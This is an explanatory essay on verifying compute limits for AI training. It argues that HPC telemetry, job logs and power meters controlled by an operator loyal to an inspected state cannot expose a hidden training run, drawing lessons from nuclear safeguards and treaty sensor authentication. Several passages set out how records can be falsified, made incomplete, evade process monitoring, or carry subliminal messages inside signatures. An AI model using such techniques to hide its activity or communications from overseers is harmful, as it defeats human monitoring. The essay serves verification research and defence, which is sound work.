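# Why a computing centre's own monitoring cannot verify the operator that runs it

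## What computing centres record, and whom the records are meant to catch

Supercomputing centres automatically record who submitted each program, which processors it used, how long it ran and, at some centres, how much electricity it drew. Engineers call these measurements and event records telemetry. Centres use them to keep an expensive machine busy, to help users whose programs malfunction, and to catch people who use the machine for unauthorised purposes. If governments one day agreed to limit the training of AI systems, the same records could seem useful as evidence of violations, but the suspect would then be the state that the record-keeper answers to.

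A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, joined into one machine by a fast network. Each node has processors, memory and a network card, like a desktop computer, and many also have graphics processors (GPUs), which speed up scientific simulation and AI training. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) reports that LUMI, the flagship of Europe's joint supercomputing undertaking, has about 260,000 processor cores, about 12,000 GPUs and roughly 200 active users a month.

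Many people can share one machine by taking turns. A job is one program run that a user submits, and the scheduler, a program on the centre's own servers, decides when each job starts and on which nodes. The operator is the organisation that runs the centre. Its system administrators have root rights, so they can read, change or delete almost anything on the computers they look after, including logs.

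### One job's path into the database

Suppose a chemist wants to simulate a protein. She connects to a login node, writes a short script that names her program and asks for 16 nodes for ten hours, and submits it to the scheduler, which on LUMI is Slurm. Up to this point she controls the record, and she can give the job and the program file any names she likes. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) points out that job logs usually hold only the program's name, which may be as uninformative as a.out, a compiler's default name for its output.

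Her control over the record mostly ends there. Slurm gives the job a number, chooses the nodes, and records when the job starts and stops. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places the scheduler and its job logs on management servers that ordinary users can reach only through fixed commands. The job then starts on nodes whose operating system and libraries the administrators configure centrally. Monitoring software on the nodes takes readings and sends them over the internal network to a collector, which writes them to a database. The management servers store and process the whole machine's logs and alert administrators to problems. They also run the service that synchronises the nodes' clocks, so the time on each entry comes from them too. A centre may send some logs to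 a security system outside the supercomputer, but the management servers gather those logs first and forward the ones that seem relevant.

So the user writes the labels, and the operator's staff control nearly everything after that.

The scheduler keeps accounts of every job, which takes almost no resources. These accounts are better at showing who ran a job and when than what the job ran. Some centres also log the software modules (ready-made settings for one program) that a job loads, but Jakobsche and colleagues consider these a poor guide, since a module may be loaded by default, as a dependency of another module, or through a job script copied from a colleague.

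Node counters measure how hard the hardware works. The Lightweight Distributed Metric Service, a monitoring system that has run on machines with thousands of nodes, can collect hundreds of these counters, covering processors, memory, network and file system. It is harder to tell from the counters which program was running, because the same program behaves differently with a different input or on a busy machine. Process-level collection comes closer to identifying the program, because a collector inside the job records which program files the job executes and which libraries they load. XALT, an older tool of this kind, writes a small file for each process and later gathers the files into a database. A power meter sits outside the node and needs no software on it.

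### The misuse behind the monitoring

Time on these machines is scarce and expensive. Copos and Peisert note that energy alone can easily cost a few million dollars a year, and that applicants for computing time have to list the programs they expect to use and sign legally binding agreements. Cryptocurrency mining is an obvious way to misuse that time, because it turns free computing into money. In 2014 researchers were caught mining digital currency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation. Jakobsche and colleagues cite press reports of a "dogecoin" operation on Harvard's research computers that same year, and of a group of Russian nuclear engineers who mined on their laboratory's supercomputer in 2018. In May 2020 the BBC reported that attackers had hijacked supercomputers in Europe to mine cryptocurrency.

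The culprits in these cases are account holders, employees and intruders, and the centre is always the victim. It had lost machine time and wanted to know who had taken it, so nobody had much reason to fear that it would falsify its logs to protect the thief.

Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, pose three questions that a centre might ask about each program: whether it resembles what this user or group normally runs, whether it resembles what people normally run for the purpose of this allocation, and whether it resembles anything on a list of programs that should not be there. All three assume that the person to watch is the user, or somebody who has stolen the user's password.

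Their method compares program files by fuzzy hash. An ordinary cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A fuzzy hash cuts the file into chunks at points that depend on the content, hashes each chunk, and joins the results. Two versions of one program then get similar fingerprints, and SSDeep, the tool they used, scores the similarity from 0 to 100. They trained a classifier on such scores, using 5,333 program files from 92 applications installed on a cluster in Basel, and held back some applications entirely to see whether the classifier would label them "unknown". Its F1 score, which combines how often the labels are right with how much the classifier misses, was 90%. The collection contained no illicit software, so they did not test the classifier on an actual miner.

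### SIREN on LUMI

SIREN applies the fuzzy-hash idea on a production machine. Linux's LD_PRELOAD setting makes the system load an extra library into each new program before any other. SIREN's library runs a little code when a program starts and again when it ends. It records the job number, the node, the user and the process, then the program file's path, size, owner and timestamps, the modules and libraries in use, and the identification string that most compilers leave behind. For programs in users' own directories, it also computes fuzzy hashes of the whole file, of the readable text inside it, and of the names of its public functions and variables. It sends the data to a central database as network messages that need no acknowledgement. Jakobsche and colleagues deliberately chose a design in which a lost message does not disturb the user's job.

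Participation was voluntary because this was an early test and users had to load the collector as a module in their own jobs; the paper gives no other reason. Twelve users did so between 11 December 2024 and 7 March 2025, and the paper reports 13,448 jobs and 2,317,859 processes.

The second number counts only processes that ran standard system programs. One user accounts for about three quarters of those processes, mostly through commands that create directories and delete files, and for 11,782 of the jobs. Programs from users' own directories, including the simulation codes, account for 9,042 processes, and Python accounts for another 23,316.

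Still, the method worked as its designers intended. It identified a program whose file name and path didn't indicate what it was. The program's hashes matched a copy of ICON, a weather and climate code, at 100 out of 100 on all six characteristics compared, and it loaded libraries typical of climate work. A support team with only the scheduler's accounts could not have identified it. Some other builds of ICON scored 0 on the raw file but 82 on the function names, which is a good reason to hash more than one characteristic.

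Jakobsche and colleagues report several gaps in SIREN's data. SIREN does not detect statically linked programs, which carry all their libraries inside one file, because they never trigger the loading step it hooks into. It also does not collect data from inside containers, the bundles in which users often package a program with everything it needs. Lost messages left fields missing in about 0.02% of jobs, and the twelve volunteers' jobs do not represent what LUMI's users run. These gaps are tolerable for a support desk but more serious for catching cheats, because a miner who links his program statically drops out of SIREN's data and appears only in the scheduler's accounts, under whatever name he chose.

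### A power meter on a rack

Copos and Peisert bypassed the user's software. Their paper came out in 2020, but they did the work between 2015 and 2017 on quad-core processors that have little in common with a current AI cluster, so the experiments are dated. Their reasoning still holds. A program calculates, fetches from memory and waits in a pattern, and the electric current follows that pattern.

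They put one sensor on the power supply of a working rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran twelve benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific codes, 50 times each. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, grouped the windows in fours, and trained a classifier on statistics of each group. Programs that finished in under 32 seconds were excluded, which left ten. The results below are for those ten, each running alone on the rack. Precision is the share of the classifier's identifications of a program that were correct, and recall is the share of that program's real samples that it found.

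| Program | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMG | 100 | 100 |
| GTC | 100 | 100 |
| MINIFE | 100 | 100 |
| BT | 93.6 | 97.0 |
| LU | 89.2 | 100 |
| SP | 94.3 | 84.0 |
| MG | 100 | 54.5 |
| EP | 51.1 | 76.2 |
| CG | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| IS | 17.0 | 100 |

The paper's summary gives precision of up to 97% and recall of 95% "even in noisy scenarios", but accuracy varied by program. The classifier identified three programs perfectly, but it almost never recognised CG and mislabelled samples of most other programs as IS. It works well for heavy programs with a distinctive pattern and badly for those with a flat current.

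Copos and Peisert created the noisy scenarios by adding recordings together instead of running several jobs at once. They reasoned that the power draw of separate nodes sums, and the laboratory's operations staff agreed that this was realistic. With ten other programs mixed in, MINIFE still scored about 93% on both measures, but SP's scores were much worse.

They wrote the method for administrators who want to spot misuse, and they say they did not consider a user who disguises a program to avoid detection. The classifier also recognises only programs from its training set. No user can switch off the meter from inside a job, which is one reason a foreign verifier might want one too. This meter, however, belonged to the rack's operator.

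### Where the guidance puts the administrator

NIST's 2024 guide, SP 800-223, divides a supercomputer into four zones and lists what might go wrong in each. A companion document, SP 800-234, adapts general federal security controls to supercomputers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page dates the draft to 1 May 2025 and the final version to 4 May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) say the final version tailors 60 controls, and they address it to security managers, compliance officers, administrators and the agency managers responsible for these machines. The rules on entry in the table's last column follow the wording of the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025).

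| Zone | What it contains | Main threats (2024 guide) | Who may log in (2025 draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Login nodes, data-transfer nodes, web portals | Password guessing, session hijacking, denial of service, malicious downloads | All authorised users and administrators |
| Computing | Compute nodes | Leaks between users, faulty software, jobs outside the centre's mission | Administrators, and users on the nodes that the scheduler gave them |
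| Data storage | File systems for users' data | Deletion, corruption, false data, disk failure | Administrators only |
| Management | Scheduler, job logs, monitoring, configuration, clock service | Intruders or users who gain administrator rights | Administrators only |

Administrators appear in every row of the last column, and they are the only group listed in the row that holds the logs. Guo and colleagues add in the 2024 guide that, depending on configuration, root rights on one compute node may amount to root rights on every system in the HPC zones. They are warning about intruders, but the same applies to the operator's staff in their everyday work.

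The same guide does recommend keeping administrators out in one case. If each user or group encrypts data with its own key, not even an administrator can read it. This protects users' secrets but leaves the job logs unchanged.

The draft tells centres to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give storage and computing the lowest priority, because the volume of logs can slow the machine down. It also lets centres trim the list of logged events and decide how long to keep the logs. This advice makes sense if the danger is an intruder seeking administrator rights. An outsider who wants to know what the chips were computing would need the reverse order, with computing and storage logged in most detail.

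AI data centres seem to be moving towards the same layout. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST released for comment in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) use the same four zones but give the management zone more monitoring, logging and compliance checking than it has on a scientific machine. They intend these additions to protect valuable data and models and to satisfy regulators, and they leave the logs with the operator's own security staff.

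Both the 2024 guide and the 2025 draft allow for dishonest employees. The guide lists careless and malicious insiders as threats, and gives the example of someone who deliberately uploads harmful code. The draft warns centres against reducing the logging of privileged actions. It says administrators with root rights should use separate, ordinary accounts for ordinary work and enter the management zone only by an approved route. It also includes a control on independent assessors, but its only addition for supercomputers is that assessors should be familiar with such machines.

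But the organisation sets these policies, approves the route and keeps the logs. The controls protect it from individual members of its staff, and they work because it wants to know what those staff do. An administrator who deletes a log entry on his own initiative has to worry that a colleague will notice. If he deletes it on the director's orders, the colleague has the same orders. Neither document gives an outsider a way to find out.

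## When the operator answers to the state under inspection

If the government orders the deletion of that log entry and the director only passes the order on, nobody inside the centre has a reason to object on the centre's behalf, and the people who would want to know are abroad. The government under suspicion is the inspected state, and the verifier is the foreign state or international body that must decide whether that government is keeping an agreement. Technical papers usually treat the operator and the inspected state as one party, the prover. Anything the operator hands over is then a declaration, its own account of what its machines did, which the verifier has to test.

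As of October 2026, no agreement limiting AI training appears to be in force or under formal negotiation. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

### The argument

1. The verifier works out what the machines did from the records that the operator hands over.
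2. The operator makes those records, stores them and chooses which ones to hand over.
3. The inspected state can tell the operator what to do.
4. An operator that has broken the agreement can therefore hand over the same records as an operator that has kept it.

If all of this is right, the verifier cannot tell from the records alone which kind of operator it is dealing with.

The argument doesn't require that operators are usually dishonest, or that any operator has ever done this. It concerns how much a clean set of records is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the verifier should take its odds that the operator is cheating and multiply them by this ratio:

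P(clean records, if the operator cheats) / P(clean records, if the operator is honest)

If a cheat can always produce clean records, and honest operators always have them, the likelihood ratio is 1. A verifier who put the chance of cheating at 20% before reading the logs should still put it at 20% after reading them all. If one forger in twenty leaves a visible mistake, clean records lower that estimate to about 19%.

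The verifier needs records with accuracy at the source, integrity and completeness. A record is accurate at the source if it was true when the system made it, and it has integrity if nobody has changed it since. Records are complete if they include everything the system should have recorded. Suppose an operator lends 500 nodes to a secret training run. It could have the scheduler log the run as a protein simulation, which makes the record inaccurate from the start. It could log the run truthfully and rewrite the entry a week later, which destroys integrity. Or it could take the 500 nodes out of the scheduler and log nothing, which leaves the records incomplete. Any one of these is enough to hide the run, and a defence against one does little about the others. For example, protecting a log from later changes doesn't ensure that its entries were true when they were made.

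In NIST's threat analysis, the organisation that runs the machine is the victim. The analysis's threat model (the statement of who may cheat, what they can do and which parts of the system to trust) therefore does not cover an operator that answers to the state under inspection.

### Two jobs called safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades. A state that owns plutonium keeps accounts of it, and guards it, so that nobody steals or loses any. International inspectors visit the same buildings because the state itself might divert plutonium to weapons. People call both activities "safeguards", and Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, complain that the shared word leads officials to use the same equipment for both. Johnston ran a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that looked for weaknesses in security devices. The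 main contrasts they draw are these:

| | Domestic safeguards | International safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cheat | Thieves, terrorists, spies, disloyal employees | The state that signed the treaty |
| Who owns the building | The party that wants to stop the cheating | The suspect |
| Whom an employee serves by hiding a violation | Himself or an outside group, against his country | Usually his own government |
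| What the cheat can draw on | The means of one person or a small group | The scientists, spies and money of a whole state |
| What the cheat risks | Injury, prison or death | Little for the individual, possibly sanctions for the state |

Judging by the size of the groups alone, Johnston and Maerli estimate that their resources differ by a factor of a million to a billion. The estimate is rough, but it explains why they object to using domestic security hardware for international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out those inspections, adopted two types of seal that American engineers had designed for domestic use. Staff at US national laboratories said they had modified the seals first, but Johnston's team examined them and found only very minor changes. One proposal would have counted the security fences around Russian nuclear sites as an aid to monitoring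 Russia, even though fences that keep thieves out don't restrict Russia, which controls the gates.

A computing centre's telemetry is in the same position as that fence. A verifier can still use it, just as the nuclear inspectors used the state's accounts. The model text for their agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 7, each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the Agency must check the system's findings. Its checks must include "independent measurements and observations". Paragraph 31 requires the Agency to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily.

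The state therefore keeps most of the records, and the inspectors take enough measurements of their own to find out whether those records are false. Computing centres already keep records of this kind, but their existing monitoring has no equivalent of the inspectors' independent measurements.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), it declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. It said its technicians had separated the plutonium in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

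An inspector who had only the report would have found little to object to, but the IAEA's inspectors also collected samples of the separated plutonium and the waste, and swipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. The Agency's laboratory in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so the amount of americium in the swipes indicated how long ago the plutonium had been purified. The analyses pointed to distinct rounds of purification in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

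The waste also didn't seem to match the plutonium. If both came from the same fuel rods, the traces of plutonium left in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes as the finished product. The share of plutonium-240 was different, which suggested that technicians had processed other rods as well. The mix also implied that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, and so that there was more plutonium than it had declared. Hans Blix, then head of the Agency, told the UN Security Council in a statement published by the IAEA (1993) that the declared plutonium and waste were like two gloves that don't match, and that there should be two more gloves somewhere.

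The samples could not show how much was missing. Blix said it might be grams or kilograms. Albright combined the inspectors' findings with information from intelligence agencies and thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

The Agency describes its task as checking that a declaration is correct and complete, which corresponds to accuracy at the source and completeness. Integrity mattered little, because the inspectors could compare a ledger with the plutonium whether or not an official in Pyongyang had altered it. The operator's technicians helped take the samples. They had to improvise a way of reaching the most radioactive waste, and North Korea said some of them received excessive doses of radiation in doing so. But they could not change the isotopes in the samples.

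Computing has no equivalent of the americium in the glove box, because processors hold no usable physical trace of what they calculated once a job has ended and the operator has cleared the memory. Separating plutonium also produces, by Blix's figures, about 200 cubic metres of waste per kilogram, which has to be stored. A training run leaves heat, which is gone within minutes, and a file of model weights that fits on a few disks. A verifier of AI training would therefore have to arrange independent measurements in advance and take them while the machines are running.

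### Testing the premises

The first premise holds only while the verifier has no other sources of evidence, but states do have some. Harack and colleagues expect satellite images and intelligence work to show the broad shape of another country's activities, such as how much it invests in chips and power supply. They don't expect these methods to reliably reveal what the chips compute. The argument about the logs still holds despite this objection, but verifiers can look for a remedy in evidence that the operator doesn't control.

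Exceptions to the second premise are easier to find. Users keep their own results, the electricity company has its own meter, and a forger must make the scheduler's accounts, the node counters and the power readings agree for thousands of jobs. This is difficult, and a verifier can make it harder by asking for many kinds of record at short notice. But the operator has years of genuine records to imitate. It can also test its attacks in secret on a replica of the verification equipment and use only those that work reliably, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper that proposes a design based on network taps. The forgers who go ahead are therefore likely to be good at it. This objection changes the premise from "cannot tell" to "cannot tell unless the forger makes a mistake", which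 made a difference of about one percentage point in the example above.

The third premise looks the most doubtful. Cankaya assumes, as a deliberate worst case, that a government and all its domestic companies act as one colluding party, but offers no evidence that companies would go along with it. Many large computing centres belong to private companies, and some of these might well refuse, because a company with foreign customers has a lot to lose if it falsifies records for its government.

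The verifier would not see a company's refusal to help its government cheat. A company that has refused and a company that has complied will both send clean logs and insist that they are independent. The possibility of refusal therefore makes cheating less likely but does not help the verifier detect it, unless the dispute reaches a court or a newspaper.

Foreign ownership is a stronger objection. If the owner is based abroad, keeps its own copy of the logs there, and collects them from equipment that the local staff cannot alter, the second premise is false for that centre, but the owner is then doing part of the verifier's job. If the owner only holds shares, the building and staff are still within the local government's reach. Cankaya doubts that anyone in an adversarial setting would trust commercial vendors to resist a foreign government, let alone their own. Joint ownership by several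 states, as with the European undertaking behind LUMI, also helps somewhat, since the host would have to deceive or persuade its partners.

Staff might also expose the deception, for example if an administrator sees the logs change and tells someone. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If each of n such people has an independent chance p of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten people and about 87% for two hundred. At a computing centre, perhaps only a few administrators would have to know, since ordinary users would notice nothing except possibly a longer queue. Many researchers may train the forbidden model, but they don't need to know what their government has told the inspectors.

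The chance p is also likely to be low where it matters most. Johnston and Maerli observe that a person who hides a treaty violation is often acting on secret orders or encouragement from his government, so he is being loyal, and a colleague who exposes him looks like a traitor.

Still, insiders do sometimes speak. According to the anti-nuclear network WISE, Kim Dai-ho, a former official at a North Korean reprocessing plant, defected to the South in May 1994 and accused the North of secretly extracting 12 kilograms of plutonium. His figure lies within Albright's range. But he came forward two years after the declaration, long after the laboratories had found the mismatch, and inspectors still have to check a defector's account. Whistleblowers weaken the argument considerably for a large commercial operator whose staff come and go and can speak freely, but only a little for a small, closed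 state laboratory. A verifier should welcome them but not conclude from their silence that there is nothing to report.

### A cheat that is afraid of being caught

If the inspected state cares about being found out, a verifier doesn't need security so perfect that no forbidden job could ever run unseen.

Cryptographers traditionally design for one of two opponents. A "semi-honest" party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, and a "malicious" party may do anything. Protocols built for semi-honest parties are efficient but give weak protection, and the stronger ones built for malicious parties are often too inefficient to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added an intermediate opponent, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They believe that this describes much behaviour in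 business, politics and diplomacy.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheat with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed under this definition, but it carries a risk of exposure.

One of their protocols shows how cheaply a designer can achieve this. One party prepares several copies of an encrypted circuit. The other party has all but one of them opened, chosen at random, and they use the copy that stayed closed. With ten copies, a cheat who corrupts one gets away with it only if the checker happens to leave that one closed, a chance of one in ten. The full formula is

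ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Here ℓ is the number of copies, and m is the number of random pieces into which the protocol splits each input bit. This splitting blocks a different trick. Setting ℓ and m to 3 gives ε = 1/2, and setting both to 10 gives about 0.9.

Cankaya applies the idea to treaties, where a state can expect to lose by cheating if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is five times the expected gain, any probability above 20% is enough. The IAEA used similar reasoning in its 1972 text, which lists deterrence "by the risk of early detection" as an aim of safeguards and allows inspectors to check random samples.

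Repetition also helps the verifier, because a long training run has to escape every check. If each check has a 5% chance of exposing the run, fifty checks have about a 92% chance. But this assumes that the checks are independent and that each has some chance of success. If all fifty rely on the operator's own logs, and the operator has falsified them consistently, the chance that any check exposes the run is close to zero. Randomly sampling those logs is therefore no substitute for measurements made independently of the operator.

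The consequences of getting caught deserve as much attention as the probability. In the strictest version of their definition, Aumann and Lindell require that a cheat who is caught gains nothing, because the threat of being caught deters bank robbers less if they can keep the money. An AI agreement would have trouble meeting that requirement, because a state caught a month after finishing a training run still has the model. Detection therefore has to come early.

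The penalties may also be mild. Johnston and Maerli note that nobody had fixed sanctions for safeguards violations in advance, and that a state might avoid them by bargaining or stalling. Albright reports that the IAEA's board voted in June 1994 to suspend technical aid to North Korea worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea responded by leaving the Agency, while the United States struggled to draft UN sanctions that China and Japan would accept. A state that expects a response this weak may accept a high risk of exposure.

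### Faults that look like cheating

Deterrence also requires the verifier to recognise cheating. Cankaya points out that a mismatch between a fingerprint and its data does not reveal its own cause. The operator may have swapped the data, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case.

Faults of this kind are routine. At SIREN's loss rate of 0.02%, a million honest jobs would produce about 200 defective entries. An operator could hide a few jobs among those 200 and blame the network. The agreement will soon collapse under false accusations if the verifier treats all 200 as violations, but if it accepts them all, the operator learns that it can pass off violations as network faults.

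Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand so that both sides know which faults occur and how often. He also suggests agreeing on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until the cause is clear. The working paper does not specify that procedure and asks readers for proposals. Nuclear safeguards have at least part of an answer to the question of how often faults occur. Under the IAEA's 1972 text, inspectors report how much material is unaccounted for in each area and the limits of accuracy of that figure, so everyone expects some discrepancy and argues only about its size.

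Blix stressed that mistakes in reporting are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up, and in North Korea some of the smaller discrepancies did go away. To explain the larger ones, North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had got mixed up with newer waste and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

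Samples of more waste could have settled the matter. In September 1992 two officials visited a building near the separation plant and saw one storey with some military equipment in it. Satellite photographs taken during construction showed another storey below, which earth now covered. The Agency asked to return and take samples there and at a second site, but North Korea refused because it said both sites were military. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records further meetings, a formal demand for access in February 1993, and North Korea's announcement in March that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the Agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. Almost ten years later the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the Agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

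The board found that North Korea had denied the Agency access to the information and places it needed for its checks, and that the Agency therefore could not verify that no diversion had taken place. It did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. Basing the finding on denied access avoids the problem of proving intent, because a state that blocks the investigation is in breach whether the original discrepancy was a lie or a mistake.

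An AI agreement could include the same rule, but the rule works only if there is still evidence to investigate. North Korea had to refuse because samples from under that floor might have exposed it. An operator with a gap in last month's logs can let inspectors in everywhere, hand over every disk and blame the gap on a faulty network card, and the inspectors may find no evidence of whether that explanation is true.

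## Records that are false when they are made

A log entry that was false when it was made is harder for inspectors to detect than a missing one, because it leaves no gap and all its copies match. Whether an entry is accurate when it is made depends on steps that the computing system carries out before it writes anything to disk, and the operator controls all of those steps.

### From the wire to the database

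Suppose a centre's database has an entry showing that node 117 drew 640 watts at 14:02:10 while running job 88412. To produce that entry, a sensor on the circuit board converted the current in a wire into a number. Firmware, the software built into a hardware device, scaled the number to watts and perhaps averaged it with the readings just before and after it. A driver, the part of the operating system that exchanges data with one piece of hardware, made the result available to other programs. A collection program then read it, added the node's name, the time and the job number, and sent it all to the database.

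| Stage | What the operator controls | Guarantee that fails if this stage goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical event | What is plugged in, and where | Accuracy: the number is right, but for something else |
| Sensor | Choice of part, position, calibration | Accuracy |
| Firmware | Installation and updates | Accuracy |
| Driver | The operating system on every node | Accuracy |
| Collection program | Settings, clock, job numbers | Accuracy of the labels, and completeness |
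| Database | Root rights on the server | Integrity and completeness |

Accuracy appears most often in the table because ordinary telemetry has no record until the collection program makes one. If the sensor measures correctly but the number changes in the driver, the record is false when it is made. A tool that watches the database for alterations will find nothing, because the record itself was never altered.

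Checking one stage also reveals little about the others. A verifier who reads the collection program's source code may conclude that it forwards whatever the driver supplies, but he still doesn't know what the driver supplies.

Engineers can, however, make the record begin earlier, at the sensor itself. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check that the message has not changed since it was signed. If the sensor signs each reading, checking the signature will reveal any change that the driver or the collection program makes afterward. Only the sensor and its surroundings still need physical protection. Designers of nuclear test monitoring adopted this method decades ago.

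### A sensor that neither side trusts

A state that wants to detect a rival's underground nuclear tests would like to have seismometers on the rival's territory, but the host then has years of access to them. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), he assumes that both the host and the monitoring state are deceitful.

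*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter (Anderson, 2020), describes how engineers fit the seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tries to dig the tube out shakes the ground, and the seismometers record it. Random inspections add to this protection.

The host also worries that a foreign instrument on its soil could report things that have nothing to do with nuclear tests, so it insists on reading everything the instrument sends. This rules out encryption, which would otherwise be a natural way to stop the host from altering the data. The instrument has to send its readings unencrypted, with something attached that proves where they came from.

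If the sensor and the monitoring state shared a secret key, the monitoring state could trust the sensor's messages, but nobody else could, since the monitoring state could use the same key to forge a report of an explosion. A public-key signature is better, because the host and other governments can check it without being able to forge it. Even then, Anderson points out, a government could disown a signed message by claiming that the official responsible for it had defected. The package therefore has to generate its own keys after both sides have sealed it. Whichever side builds the package might also hide extra functions inside, so designers proposed that it build several and let the other side take some apart, much as in the protocol with the encrypted circuits.

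Simmons's final scheme links two or more private authentication channels in a chain. Each party contributes one part and has to trust only that part. A forgery escapes detection only if all the parties collude. No party can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone, and an outside arbiter can check the result. Nobody has to keep any of the data secret. Simmons concluded that a complete technical solution was now available.

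It is complete for the problem he set. He assumes that a working system for acquiring the data exists, and that the only opportunities for deception lie in forging, modifying or resending the data, so he takes accuracy at the source as given. This is reasonable for a seismometer under concrete, because the instrument can detect disturbances around it and a host cannot easily keep the ground still during an explosion. It would be a poor assumption for a power meter clipped to a cable in the operator's machine room.

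### Messages hidden in signatures

A host can read everything a sensor sends and still not understand all of it. Simmons learned this from a plan for counting missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's account, giant trucks would move 100 missiles around at random. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report and sign one bit showing whether the silo held a missile.

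The United States could read that bit, but it could not rule out that the signature carried more. Ten extra bits can take 1,024 values, enough to give every silo in the field its own number. A Soviet planner who learned which silos held missiles would need to hit only 100 targets.

Simmons called such a hidden path a subliminal channel. In his first version, summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the sender uses some of a message's authentication bits to carry a hidden message. If the sender uses ℓ of the r bits this way, the protection against forgery falls to r − ℓ bits. With r = 30, a forger's chance of guessing correctly is about one in a billion. Hiding ten bits raises it to about one in a million, which nobody would notice in practice. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel is as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

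Some later signature schemes made the channel practical because they use a fresh random number for each signature. One message then has many valid signatures, and the signer can keep generating them until one contains the bits he wants to send. Simmons put the capacity by 1998 at potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature. Anderson's remedy is a scheme with no random choice, such as RSA, in which a given message and key always produce the same signature.

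An operator that hosts a foreign verifier's sensor would have the same worry. A sensor that signs one reading a second, with 200 hidden bits per reading, could send out about two megabytes a day. That is far too little to steal a large AI model, but two readings could carry a 256-bit encryption key if the sensor could learn one. A verifier who wants to place sensors in a host's machine room should expect the host to ask how the signatures work.

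### Stations that host states run

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System, which records seismic waves, sound in the sea and the air, and radioactive traces. Host states run the stations, and the data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna and to national data centres. In 1996, the year the treaty opened for signature, the Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. With a shared secret key, any of the many member states able to check the data could also have forged them.

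Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how monitoring stations sign their data. A security token at the station generates a pair of keys. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to the station. The station signs each frame of data, and the data centres check the signature against the certificate. If the check fails, the International Data Centre does not use the frame to detect events. Instructions to the station need signatures too, including orders to calibrate an instrument. This is sensible because a calibration changes the meaning of every later reading.

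The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that registers when someone opens it. At the seismic and acoustic stations, the state of that switch is sent in the same stream as the measurements. A lock and a switch are much weaker protection than a steel tube in concrete. People also manage the stations' cryptographic keys, and the CTBTO's April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, was to teach them how to generate key pairs and install certificates. If they work for the host state, a valid signature proves that the data came from a device that the host's own staff set up.

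Sandia's approach combines data signatures and locked vaults with geophysics. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. This comparison tests whether a reading was true in the first place, which no signature can do. An underground explosion large enough to matter sends waves through many countries, so a host that falsified its own station's data would have to make them agree with data from stations it doesn't run. Different kinds of sensor also overlap. *Putting the CTBT into practice* gives the example of the Arctic and the Mediterranean, where underwater microphones have limited coverage but seismic stations pick up signals that pass from the sea into the land.

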